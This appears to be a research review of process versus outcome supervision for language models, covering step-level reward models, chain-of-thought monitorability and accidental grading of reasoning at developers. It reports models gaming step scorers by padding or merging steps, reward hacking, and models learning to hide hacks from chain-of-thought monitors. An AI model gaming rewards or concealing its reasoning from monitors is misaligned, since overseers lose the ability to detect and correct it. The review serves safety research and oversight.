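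Stuhlmüller and Byun also explained why developers might not adopt process supervision. Developers can almost always improve a system on any single measure by training all its parts together for the final result, but the parts then lose the separate meanings that a person could check. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way had already replaced more structured ones. Process supervision would therefore need to perform about as well as outcome supervision for developers to keep using it.

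### How a process reward model works

Developers usually judge steps with a process reward model (PRM), a model that reads a problem and a partial solution and scores the latest step. An outcome reward model scores the solution as a whole. Building a PRM takes three stages:

1. A language model writes many step-by-step solutions.
2. People or programs label the steps. Uesato and colleagues asked people to find the first major mistake, then counted every earlier step as correct and everything from the mistake onwards as incorrect.
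3. The developer trains a model to predict these labels.

The developer can then have the language model write many solutions to a new problem and keep the one the PRM scores highest, which leaves the language model's weights unchanged. Alternatively, the developer can use the scores as rewards in RL, which updates the weights.

Suppose the problem is: "Two bags hold two apples each, and an apple costs 30p. What do the apples cost altogether?" The step scores below are invented, and each is the PRM's estimate of the probability that the step is correct:

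| Solution | Outcome reward | Step scores | Product of step scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 = 4 apples; 4 × 30p = 120p | 1 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 bags + 2 apples = 4 apples; 4 × 30p = 120p | 1 | 0.10, 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 2 × 2 = 4 apples; 4 × 30p = 100p | 0 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.05 |

The solution that adds bags to apples gets the right answer only because both numbers happen to be two. Outcome reward can't distinguish it from the sound solution, so RL on outcomes would reinforce the bad addition. Multiplying the step scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, gives the sound solution a much higher score. Step-level reward would discourage only the addition. It would also give the last solution credit for its correct first line, which outcome reward penalises along with the mistake.

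*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes scores for whether a step is correct from scores for how likely it is to lead to the right answer. Adding bags to apples scores highly by the second standard, because the rest of the solution then reaches the right answer. The second kind of score is outcome supervision spread over the steps.

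### The first experiments

Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison in 2022, on school maths problems. They measured how often each model's final answer was wrong. They also had people check 200 correctly answered problems per model for faulty steps. In each case the model wrote 96 solutions, from which the researchers selected an answer by majority vote or with a reward model:

| Training | How they chose the answer | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
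|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked solutions | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| RL on final answers | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating worked solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| RL on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation, then RL on the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then RL on the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

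Training on final answers alone produced nearly as many right answers as imitating worked solutions, but the reasoning behind its right answers was more often faulty. The figures for faulty steps are rough because the checkers often disagreed. The 19.8% in the table would fall to 7.9% if a fault counted only when both checkers saw it, and rise to 31.7% if one checker were enough.

More surprisingly, the outcome reward model was almost as good as the PRM at avoiding faulty steps. It was trained only on whether final answers were right, yet its scores after each line agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model found it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer and check against it. They warn that the finding may be specific to maths, where a wrong step usually leads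 to a wrong answer. In other tasks, a bad step can improve the measured result, for example when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction.

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues tested the methods on harder, competition-style math problems, using a model based on GPT-4 and far more labels. The model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and a reward model chose one. The PRM chose a correct solution for 78.2% of problems and the outcome reward model for 72.4%. The gap widened as the number of solutions grew. In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI called this a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performed better, but said it didn't know whether the result would extend beyond math.

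OpenAI's researchers used the PRM only to rank the problem-solving model's answers. They did not train that model by RL, although the announcement describes the method as rewarding each correct step, which could suggest that they did. This is an important limit on the result. When a PRM ranks answers, a flaw in it does damage only if one of the solutions happens to exploit it. In RL, the model keeps changing in whatever direction raises the score, so it is much more likely to find the flaw and then exploit it every time.

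Later experiments confirmed the advantage in ranking. Liu and colleagues collect results on competition maths in which process reward models (PRMs) beat outcome reward models by about 2 to 10 percentage points. The score rose from 40.4% to 44.5% with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and from 45.3% to 47.0% with a DeepSeek model. The largest gain, from 45% to 55% with Google's Gemma 9B, came from using the PRM to guide a search while the model was still writing the solution, so it doesn't reflect better ranking of finished answers alone.

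### Why outcome reward won in RL

The best-known case against step-level reward in RL comes from DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company first trained a model, R1-Zero, with no fine-tuning on examples. A simple program rewarded the model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. Its score on the AIME maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

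DeepSeek had also tried process reward models early in the project and given them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises its reasons:

- It is hard to say what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- A model trained by RL will find ways to exploit a learned step scorer, and retraining the scorer complicates the whole process.

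Steps are even harder to define and judge when a model reasons freely. During training, R1-Zero began to write "wait" and go back over its work. Under Uesato and colleagues' labelling rule, everything after the first major mistake counts as incorrect, including the point where the model notices and fixes it. A PRM trained on such labels could teach a model not to correct itself. A developer could write a better rule, but labellers would then have to follow many pages of false starts and decide which ones mattered.

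DeepSeek's objection to learned scorers applied to outcome reward models too. For general requests, such as writing, it had no program to check the answer, so it used learned models of helpfulness and safety. It used them only for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. R1 showed that a developer could get strong reasoning without PRMs, though one developer's early failure with them doesn't prove that nobody could make them work.

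#### The price of labels

Step labels are expensive when people write them. *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the cost prohibitive at large scale. At half a minute each, the 800,000 labels that Lightman and colleagues collected would take about 6,700 hours to write. A leading developer could easily afford that once, but harder problems need scarcer experts, and a scorer trained on an old model's mistakes may miss new kinds of mistakes that a better model makes. Label quality is also a problem. Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of their labelled data because the labellers disagreed too much or had flagged the problem as ambiguous.

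Automatic labelling is cheaper than human labelling. A method called Math-Shepherd has a language model continue from a given step several times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step scores 0.75. These labels measure a step's chance of success, so a wrong step can score well if the model still often reaches the right answer from it. They also require a known final answer, which the tasks that most concerned Stuhlmüller and Byun don't have. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that labels of this kind are often worse than human ones.

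By 2026 the cost of labels had become a weaker objection. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a scorer that writes out a check of each step and then judges whether the final answer is right. Training rewards only the final judgement, but the scorer learns to check the steps carefully because doing so makes that judgement more accurate. A model with 4 billion weights learned this from about 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong. It scored 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a solution. Much larger models such as Claude 4.7 Opus scored lower when researchers only prompted them to judge the steps, but OpenAI's o1-mini scored higher.

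*LeanPRM* (2026) trains a scorer for proofs in ordinary language, using labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs line by line. These labels don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they are available only for mathematics that somebody can translate into Lean's formal language.

#### How models game a step scorer

Cheaper labels don't stop a model from exploiting the scorer. The simplest weakness comes from adding up the step scores. A solution with three steps scored at 0.9 each earns 2.7. If the model adds ten obvious but useless steps scored at 0.99 each, it earns 12.6.

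*Stop Summation* (2025) reports several failures when a PRM supplied the reward in RL. With summed scores, one model learned to think at length and avoid committing to a solution, where it might make a mistake. When the researchers changed the formula for the baseline that scores are compared with, the new one happened to favour answers with fewer steps. The model then learned to write everything as one long step, which left the PRM with no separate steps to check.

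The paper's remedy is to judge a solution by its worst step. In the padding example, the lowest score is 0.9 with or without the extra steps, so padding earns no extra reward. This remedy helped, but the researchers also recommend adding some reward for correct final answers. Even then, a run in which they had doubled the weight of the step scores collapsed at training step 365.

The scorer itself also has weaknesses. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) cites evidence that PRMs often respond to superficial signs of consistency without following the logic. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that RL can exploit this tendency, which makes a PRM a poor main source of reward. A program that compares a number with the known answer has far fewer weaknesses. On maths problems with reliable answers, outcome reward may therefore be harder to game than step-level reward, the reverse of what Stuhlmüller and Byun expected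 in general. Their argument is stronger where the measure of results is poor.

### Does learning from results need more data?

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proved that the apparent advantage of step labels, which tell the model where it went wrong, is smaller than many researchers had thought.

Suppose a robot passes through 20 rooms in a row, choosing the left or right door in each, and both doors lead to the same next room. There are 40 combinations of room and door, and 2²⁰ routes, or just over a million. Jia and colleagues show that data with good coverage of the individual choices is enough to learn from, even when each example comes with only a total score. The robot therefore doesn't need examples of a large share of the routes. Learning from step scores needs the same coverage of individual choices.

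Learning from outcomes may still take more data, but by a factor that grows at most polynomially with the number of steps (no faster than some fixed power of it). The factor therefore can't double with every extra step, but it could still be large in practice. If it were the square of the number of steps, it would be 400 for 20 steps and 250,000 for 500. So the theorem is compatible with Ord's calculation that a pass or fail carries very little information per token.

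Its main assumption is hard to meet for language models. In the example, every route leads through the same rooms. But Yang and colleagues describe a language model's situation as the prompt plus everything it has written so far, so two different openings never lead to the same situation. Covering individual choices well is then nearly as hard as covering whole solutions well. This affects both kinds of supervision, so the comparison between them still holds, but the guarantee may not be much use for either.

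Jia and colleagues also prove that a developer who can check answers, or have the model continue from any point, can calculate a good step reward from outcomes. Suppose a model would solve a problem 40% of the time from its present position and 70% of the time after a certain step. The step's advantage is the difference, 0.3. They prove that the advantage can serve as an optimal step reward, whereas rewarding the 70% itself can produce worse results. For example, a step that lowers the chance of success from 95% to 90% does harm, but it would score higher than the helpful step if the reward were the chance of success after the step.

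They suggest that if step labels have given better results in practice, the algorithms used to learn from outcomes are probably the cause. That is a good reason not to buy step labels just to save data. However, the theorem takes the reward as given and does not cover loopholes in it. If a hack raises the chance of passing the tests from 40% to 100%, its advantage is 0.6, and a step reward based on advantage will teach the model to use the hack.

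### Step-level reward in 2025 and 2026

Most RL on language models in 2026 still gives no reward until the end of an answer, according to Yang and colleagues. Researchers continue to get mixed results from step-level reward. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* compared different mixtures on a small model and tested it on 1,319 school maths problems:

| Share of the reward that came from steps | Problems solved |
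|---|---|
| No RL | 33.1% |
| 0% (outcome only) | 53.8% |
| 10% | 49.3% |
| 50% | 57.4% |
| 90% | 61.1% |
| 100% (steps only) | 63.7% |

Here step-level reward alone beat outcome reward alone by 10 points. The 10% mixture did worse than no step reward, which is odd if step rewards help and suggests that chance or details of the set-up affected the results. Liu and colleagues report the opposite from a method called PAPO, whose developers found that rewarding steps alone led to reward hacking and then a collapse in training. Multiplying the step and outcome rewards gave only small, inconsistent gains over outcome reward alone. The difference might be partly due to how long or intensively each team trained its models, because a model needs time to find a scorer's weaknesses.

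Many newer methods use outcomes as the main reward and step scores for finer distinctions. PAPO uses the PRM only to compare solutions that reach the right answer. In the apple example, both solutions that reach 120p would earn the outcome reward, and the sound one would earn more for its reasoning. The solution that ends in 100p would get no credit for its good first step. This prevents a model from earning step reward by padding a wrong answer, although it could still pad a right one. VPPO, another method in the survey, uses the PRM to find the first mistake in a failed solution, then rewards the steps before it and penalises the rest.

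Step scores can also help when outcomes provide no signal. R1's training algorithm had the model attempt each problem 16 times and compared each attempt's score with the average. If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. For a problem the model solves 1% of the time, all 16 fail about 85% of the time. A PRM can still give higher scores to failed attempts that started well than to those that were hopeless from the beginning. ARBOR, a method for search agents, adds step scores when the outcome rewards are tied.

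#### Long agent tasks

Tied and delayed outcome rewards make step-level reward more attractive for long agent tasks. DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering tasks for R1 because each evaluation took so long, and R1 was not much better at them than the company's earlier model. A step scorer could give feedback before a long task ends.

But actions are harder to score than lines of algebra. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that an agent's action often isn't clearly right or wrong, so developers have to estimate its value from what eventually happens. For instance, opening a file might be a sensible way to look for a bug even if the bug is elsewhere. One scorer, AgentPRM, rates an action by how much progress it makes and how promising the resulting position is. Such scores may improve learning, but if they come from outcomes, they reinforce any early step that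 sets up a successful hack, which is what MONA tries to prevent.

The same paper proposes replacing learned scorers with small programs that check each operation, for example by testing whether it returned the right kind of data. A model can't use flattery to raise its score on these checks. But they can confirm only that a step has the right form, and an agent can pass a long series of them without doing anything useful.

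#### Tasks with no checkable answer

When no program can check an answer, many developers of training methods now use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model applies to the answer. A rubric for a policy memo might include estimating the costs and identifying who would bear them. Liu and colleagues describe methods that train one model to write the rubric and another to apply it. They also describe a method that updates the rubric as the model being trained improves.

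Most of these judges score the finished answer rather than each step. The reward is still overseer approval, since nobody waits to find out whether the policy works. In that sense, process supervision is still used for the kind of task Stuhlmüller and Byun had in mind. It also still has the weakness of RLHF, because a model can learn to write memos that look good to the judge.

*PRO-Step* (2026) notes that research on step scorers has mostly stayed with formal reasoning. It extends step scorers to questions a model answers by searching through documents, where each step must follow logically and be supported by the passages found. This is close to the literature review that Ought wanted to build, but those questions usually still have known answers. The case for process supervision is therefore least tested on tasks without known answers, where a fair test is difficult because the researchers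 would also lack an agreed way to tell which method had done better.

### Does judging steps limit a model to what its judges understand?

Ngo's objection to myopic training largely applies to step-level reward too, because someone has to understand each step. Uesato and colleagues say that process supervision can be competitive in general only if people get better at judging, perhaps with help from AI. DeepSeek left R1-Zero's reasoning unconstrained because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit the model.

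*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that existing process reward models usually failed on maths harder than their training problems, and that ordinary language models prompted to criticise each step did better. The reward models' failure is a serious problem for training a frontier model, which is supposed to move on to problems harder than those its reward model was trained on.

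The usual reply is that checking a step is easier than thinking of it, and there is good evidence for this in maths. For the outcome reward model in the 2022 experiment, checking steps seems to have been easier than solving the problem, and a 4-billion-weight model can now find mistakes better than some far larger ones. Judges also improve when they reason before giving a score. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which judges that wrote a critique chose better answers than judges built on the same model that output only a number. On one set of competition problems the score rose from about 80% to 87%, and on physics questions outside the judges' training it rose from about 64% to 73%.

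But this reply applies much better to whether a step is correct than to whether it is useful. Lean can confirm every line of a proof that no mathematician would have thought of, so rewarding correct steps need not limit a model to familiar ideas. But Lean will also confirm true lines that don't help to complete the proof. To reward a strange but useful step, a judge has to recognise that it is a good idea before the result is known, which can take as much insight as having the idea. When AlphaGo played move 37, for example, it was easy to check that the move was legal but hard to tell that it was good.

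If the judge looked ahead to see whether the step succeeds, that would bring back outcome supervision and its loopholes, as in the loan experiment with MONA. An explanation from the model could help the judge assess the step without looking ahead, but only if the explanation is honest.

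## Should a model's written reasoning be rewarded or left alone?

A judge can trust a model's explanation only if training hasn't taught the model to write whatever the judge likes. Step-level reward risks teaching this because it shapes the chain of thought directly. Many safety researchers want to read the chain of thought as evidence of what a model intends, so they want developers to leave it unrewarded.

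OpenAI has held both views. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI argued that process supervision was inherently safer because it directly rewards a well-behaved chain of thought. The company now has a policy against grading the chain of thought when it trains reasoning models.

### What readable reasoning offers

Researchers call a model monitorable if an observer, usually another language model, can tell important things about its behaviour, such as whether it is about to cause harm. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* (December 2025) found that monitors that read the chain of thought did far better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Longer chains of thought were also easier to monitor.

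The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Tomek Korbak and co-authors from several organisations, explains why a model's written reasoning should contain useful evidence. Nearly all frontier models are Transformers, a type of network that puts each token through a fixed number of layers. If a task needs a longer sequence of steps than the layers allow, some of the working has to pass through the text. Pretraining gives models a strong tendency to use ordinary language in that text, though a model could in principle give words private meanings that people wouldn't understand.

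*CoT Monitoring*, a paper OpenAI published in 2025, found that penalising bad reasoning can teach a model to hide its intentions while it continues to misbehave. Light pressure of this kind did produce more capable and better-behaved agents. The paper uses the term "monitorability tax" for the gains a developer gives up by avoiding such pressure.

Google has since reported similar evidence in its safety card for Gemini 4 Argon (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). In a small experimental run with pressure on the reasoning, the share of reward hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

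Korbak and his co-authors recommend more research into monitorability, and investment in monitoring alongside existing safety methods. They also recommend that frontier developers "consider the impact of development decisions on CoT monitorability". This is much weaker than a ban, because a developer could consider the impact, decide that a more capable model was worth the loss of monitorability, and still have followed the recommendation.

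### Process, outcome or a mixture

Supporters of rewarding only the process argue that a model has no reason to conceal a hack if hacking earns it nothing. This argument holds only if the model is trained with a short horizon, as in MONA. Process reward also makes the written reasoning weak evidence about any bad aims the model picked up elsewhere, because training has rewarded it for writing what the overseer wants to read.

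The opposite position is to reward outcomes alone and leave the reasoning untouched. The model still has an incentive to hack and may well learn to, but nothing in the reward favours hiding its hacks. A developer who reads about a hack in the chain of thought can repair the faulty test. The chain of thought stays useful for finding hacks only as long as nobody trains on it.

A third group thinks that either kind of reward is acceptable alone and that the danger comes from mixing them. Rewards for results can conflict with rewards for reasoning that looks good. Many of the newer step-level methods, such as PAPO, combine the two.

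The harm from mixing the two rewards probably depends on the task. They seldom conflict in maths, but conflict much more in a programming task where cheating is the easiest way to pass. This may partly explain why, according to *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, earlier experiments gave inconsistent results on whether RL damages monitorability.

One suggested compromise is to have the model reason in private at each step and then present a proposal. The overseer would score only the proposal, with a short horizon to prevent multi-step hacks. A monitor would read the private reasoning for signs of a single-step hack, but its findings would not affect the reward.

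### The rule against grading, and how developers broke it

Keeping the reasoning out of the reward sounds easy, but both Anthropic and OpenAI have failed to do it. In each case a grader could see chains of thought during RL:

| Developer | Models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Share of episodes not stated |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end of training |
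| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | About 8% of episodes |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% of episodes |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 Instant to GPT-5.4 Instant, GPT-5.3 mini, GPT-5.4 mini | Some RL runs |

The reasoning may not affect the score even when the grader can see it, so these figures are upper limits on how much of the training the reasoning influenced.

#### Anthropic

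The Opus 4 case seems to have come from unclear priorities about whether to avoid such training, and the later ones from technical errors. Anthropic reported that the 8% error affected only office tasks, using a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and maths problems. The company's risk report relies little on being able to monitor the chain of thought, so the error did limited damage to its safety argument.

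Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* is more critical. Redwood says the error significantly reduces confidence that the models' reasoning would reveal any intent to misbehave. It is more worried about what the repeated failures imply for later systems, where a similar mistake could be catastrophic.

Redwood thinks the larger error was easy to catch. Someone could have inspected 100 random examples of what the graders received. If 8% of episodes have a fault, the chance that at least one of the 100 shows it is

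1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%

The same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the earlier Opus 4.6 error. To catch errors that rare, a developer could automatically alter the chain of thought in many records, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the reward changes. Redwood guesses that building a reasonably reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

#### OpenAI

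OpenAI built an automated system to look for cases where it had accidentally graded a model's chain of thought during RL, and found some. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, the company reports no clear loss of monitorability, but says it can't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept its policy against such grading. GPT-5.5 was not among the affected models.

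OpenAI reached its conclusion mainly because access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and because the models' results on its monitorability tests stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the same monitorability score, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood staff saw a draft and published their assessment as *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. They mostly agreed with OpenAI, and the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern they would otherwise have had about deploying the models.

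The remaining concern is rare effects. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader had marked it down only in those. Since 1.5% of all episodes were affected, that would be 15 in every million. The model might learn to stop mentioning the wish without any change in its score on general monitorability tests. Redwood put the chance that the training had suppressed such statements at perhaps 3%. Even if it had, the reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action as the model prepared it. The main loss would be early evidence that the model had bad aims.

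The comparison of graders can't rule out small effects either. OpenAI found that graders with and without access to the reasoning agreed about as often as two graders without access whose instructions differed slightly. If the two without access disagree 3% of the time, an effect on 1% of scores could go unnoticed. Redwood guesses that the whole training run may have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case 1% of the affected 1.5% would be 1.5 billion tokens. That may be more RL than in almost any published experiment on how quickly monitorability breaks down.

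OpenAI's strongest reply is a set of experiments in which it deliberately graded the reasoning. All but one experiment had more affected samples than any released model, and the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI measured changed little. Redwood found this compelling for those properties but thinks rare admissions of bad aims might respond differently. It also notes that the case would not convince a reader who didn't trust OpenAI to report its evidence fairly.

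### Unrewarded reasoning can change too

Keeping all graders away from the chain of thought may not be enough to keep it monitorable. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that rewarding only the outputs for looking safe can make the reasoning look safe too. The model may generalize from its outputs to its reasoning, and training may reinforce safe-looking reasoning because it tends to come before safe-looking outputs. The paper's two countermeasures improved both monitorability and performance compared with ordinary training.

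Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that such spillover matters more at Anthropic than the accidents do. He guesses that Claude models write out significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models, largely because they don't distinguish strongly between private reasoning and the reply. They sometimes think in the reply, so training on replies affects their thinking. Redwood adds that a model fine-tuned on an earlier model's outputs may inherit the earlier model's unreliable reasoning. It therefore warns campaigners and company staff not to focus too much on the ban on grading.

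*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that RL on checkable results can also make reasoning more monitorable, even when that isn't a goal of the training. The likely cause is sharpening, which makes the reasoning more predictable. But the gains were negligible when the training tasks were too hard, and allowing longer reasoning in training sometimes reduced them even as performance improved. Reasoning was also less monitorable on harder test tasks, and hard tasks are where people most need to understand what a model is doing.

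### Better pretraining makes models harder to read

The proposals to rely on imitation assumed that language models would be easy to monitor because they reason in readable text. OpenAI's research from November 2026 weakens that assumption. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied two abilities that make monitoring harder. One is solving problems without any chain of thought. The other is controllability, or how well a model can shape its written reasoning on request, for instance by avoiding a certain word. A model that controls its reasoning well might also be able to leave out incriminating thoughts.

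Wang and colleagues found that a model's ability to work without writing anything down improves as the base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how unsure a model is about the next token of a text. At a perplexity of 8, it is as unsure as if it had to choose among eight equally likely tokens. Pretraining aims to lower perplexity, so better pretraining also improves this ability. Some changes to the network's architecture improved it too. RL and training on text written by models could increase controllability. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

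The result about RL differs from findings earlier in the year. In March 2026, OpenAI reported controllability scores of only 0.1% to 15.4% for the models it tested. Scores were higher for larger models, but fell with longer reasoning and with more training after pretraining.

The link with perplexity supports the LessWrong commenter's expectation that a modest base model with a lot of RL would write out more of its reasoning than an equally capable model built by pretraining alone. But RL may also give the model more control over what it writes. A developer who replaced RL with enough extra pretraining to match its performance would avoid some of that control, but the model would need to write out less of its reasoning. Pretraining-heavy models are therefore easier to read if the developer also accepts lower capability, as the 2024 post proposed, but not necessarily otherwise.

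draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link and asks every frontier developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to the length of task they can do without written reasoning. OpenAI has already done so. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release, sees a similar trend. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than the institute expected.

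### The debate over GPT-6 Astra

The trend became a public dispute in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said in its safety report that Astra was less monitorable than earlier models. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a long commentary on the release, quotes the figures for controllability, which measures how often a model follows instructions about how to write its reasoning. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the rate was 60.9% for Astra, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra was by far the best GPT model at maths without a chain of thought, although some test problems may have appeared in its training data.

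The news site The Information then reported that Astra used recurrent depth, a technique in which a model processes the same text several times before it writes the next token. The repetition lets the model do more calculation that nobody can read. Greenblatt wrote that the architecture might be the worst development for AI safety to date, mainly because developers could increase the number of repetitions until a model hardly needed to write its reasoning.

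OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered that the longest chain of calculation in Astra was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that he wanted to prevent a race towards unmonitorable models. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper, which also asked developers to evaluate and report how monitorable their models are. Pachocki's answer reassured several critics about Astra's architecture, but not about the general trend.

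People also disagree about the cause of the decline. Korbak, by then at OpenAI, attributed it to a jump in intelligence, not to the new architecture or direct pressure on the reasoning. He also reported that control had increased during Astra's RL, which had not happened with previous models. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decline is too large to be explained by greater capability alone, and suggests that something else in training also changed. If Korbak is right, a strict rule against grading the reasoning would not have prevented the decline. If another change in training contributed, a developer may be able to find and reverse it.

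Pachocki gave a more detailed explanation in his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), where he wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on such monitoring "is progressively diminishing". Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which blurs the line between supervised output and private reasoning. This resembles Greenblatt's explanation for Claude. It also suggests that long agent tasks make the rule harder to keep, even for a developer who is trying to keep it.

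OpenAI's staff disagree about how much the chain of thought is worth defending. Joshua Achiam called it too fragile to be a long-term basis for safety. Yo Shavit, of the OpenAI Foundation, replied that a tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it while it is useful and has no replacement. Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, called it the best current tool for safety and interpretability. Some of their colleagues expect methods that read a model's internal calculations to become more useful within a year, but Greenblatt thinks that would happen only if the chain of thought had lost nearly all its value by then. Korbak says the monitors OpenAI uses in practice still work reliably on Astra for now, because they have access to its actions as well as its reasoning.

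### Training for informative reasoning

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewarding a model's chain of thought for being informative, without judging whether the reasoning is good. The model gets more reward when its chain of thought makes its output easier to predict, whatever that output is, so it can get as much for admitting to a hack as for describing honest work. This differs from all the positions so far, which treat rewarding the chain of thought as either a way to approve good steps or a danger to avoid. Bakker and Anwar presented the idea on LessWrong on 3 December 2026.

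The model answers the same prompt several times, and each answer then earns

(1 ÷ length of the answer) × log(p ÷ average p)

Here p is the probability of the answer given the reasoning that led to it. "Average p" is the mean probability of that answer over all the chains of thought the model wrote for the prompt.

Suppose a model writes four chains of thought, and a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after the chain that led to it but 0.2 after each of the other three. The average probability across the four chains is 0.35, so the reward is log(0.8 ÷ 0.35), or about 0.83. If the chains are so vague that the answer has a probability of 0.5 after any of them, the reward is log(1), which is 0.

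One addition concentrates training on the less informative chains of thought, so that a model can't do well on average by making its clearest reasoning even clearer. Another is a penalty that limits how much the model can change which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning. Without it, the model could earn reward by inventing a private code that predicts its answers perfectly but is meaningless to a human reader.

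Anwar and colleagues tested the method on a small model, with 7 billion weights, that they had trained to cheat at programming tasks without revealing it:

| Training | Attempts that hacked | Attempts that really solved the task | Hacks the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new method | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Informativeness reward only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
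| Informativeness reward and penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With both parts of the method, undetected hacks fell from about 85% of attempts to about 17%. Much of the improvement came from the model hacking less, rather than reasoning more openly about its remaining hacks. Without the penalty, the model hacked least, but most of its attempts failed and the monitor raised many more false alarms.

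In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to write shorter reasoning, which cuts costs but leaves out steps that a monitor may need. On difficult science questions, the model's monitorability fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale of 0 to 4, as scored by another language model. The new method recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the savings in length. On AIME maths problems, it recovered only 24% of the loss. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe behaviour in models whose reasoning had not been damaged.

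The method needs no monitor during training, so training doesn't show the model which monitor to evade. But Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its reasoning. The reward also depends on how well the reasoning predicts the model's actions, not on whether it explains them. An agent that wrote "I will now delete the log files" and then deleted them would score well even if it didn't say why.

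## Has any developer kept these features on purpose?

No leading developer is known to train its released models under a deliberate limit of this kind. Anthropic and OpenAI both published arguments for process supervision in 2023, and researchers at Google DeepMind built and tested MONA, but all three companies have since expanded their use of RL. Their training still includes parts of the older approach, some for safety and some because they are cheap or nobody has found a substitute.

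| Developer | Published support | Research | Released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A 2023 statement that favoured limiting training to process-oriented learning | Constitutional AI, in which an AI judge applies written principles; training on stories of good conduct | RL on long coding and computer-use tasks |
| OpenAI | A 2023 announcement that called process supervision better for alignment | Step-level reward models for maths | Reasoning models trained on results, with a policy of leaving the reasoning ungraded |
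| Google DeepMind | Individual researchers; no company statement found | The 2022 comparison of process and outcome feedback; MONA | No use of MONA found |

### Anthropic

Anthropic came closest to endorsing a limit on how AI is trained. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares two ways of learning a task. A learner can try strategies until one works, or practise with an expert coach who corrects its methods and may not mind whether the practice rounds succeed. The company wrote that limiting AI training to the second kind of learning "might be the simplest way to ameliorate a host of issues with advanced AI".

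It gave three reasons. An AI system would have to justify its steps to people, so experts would continue to understand them. The system would get no reward for succeeding in a harmful or incomprehensible way. And people, or AI systems acting for them, would give a low score to any step towards deceiving someone or acquiring resources the system didn't need.

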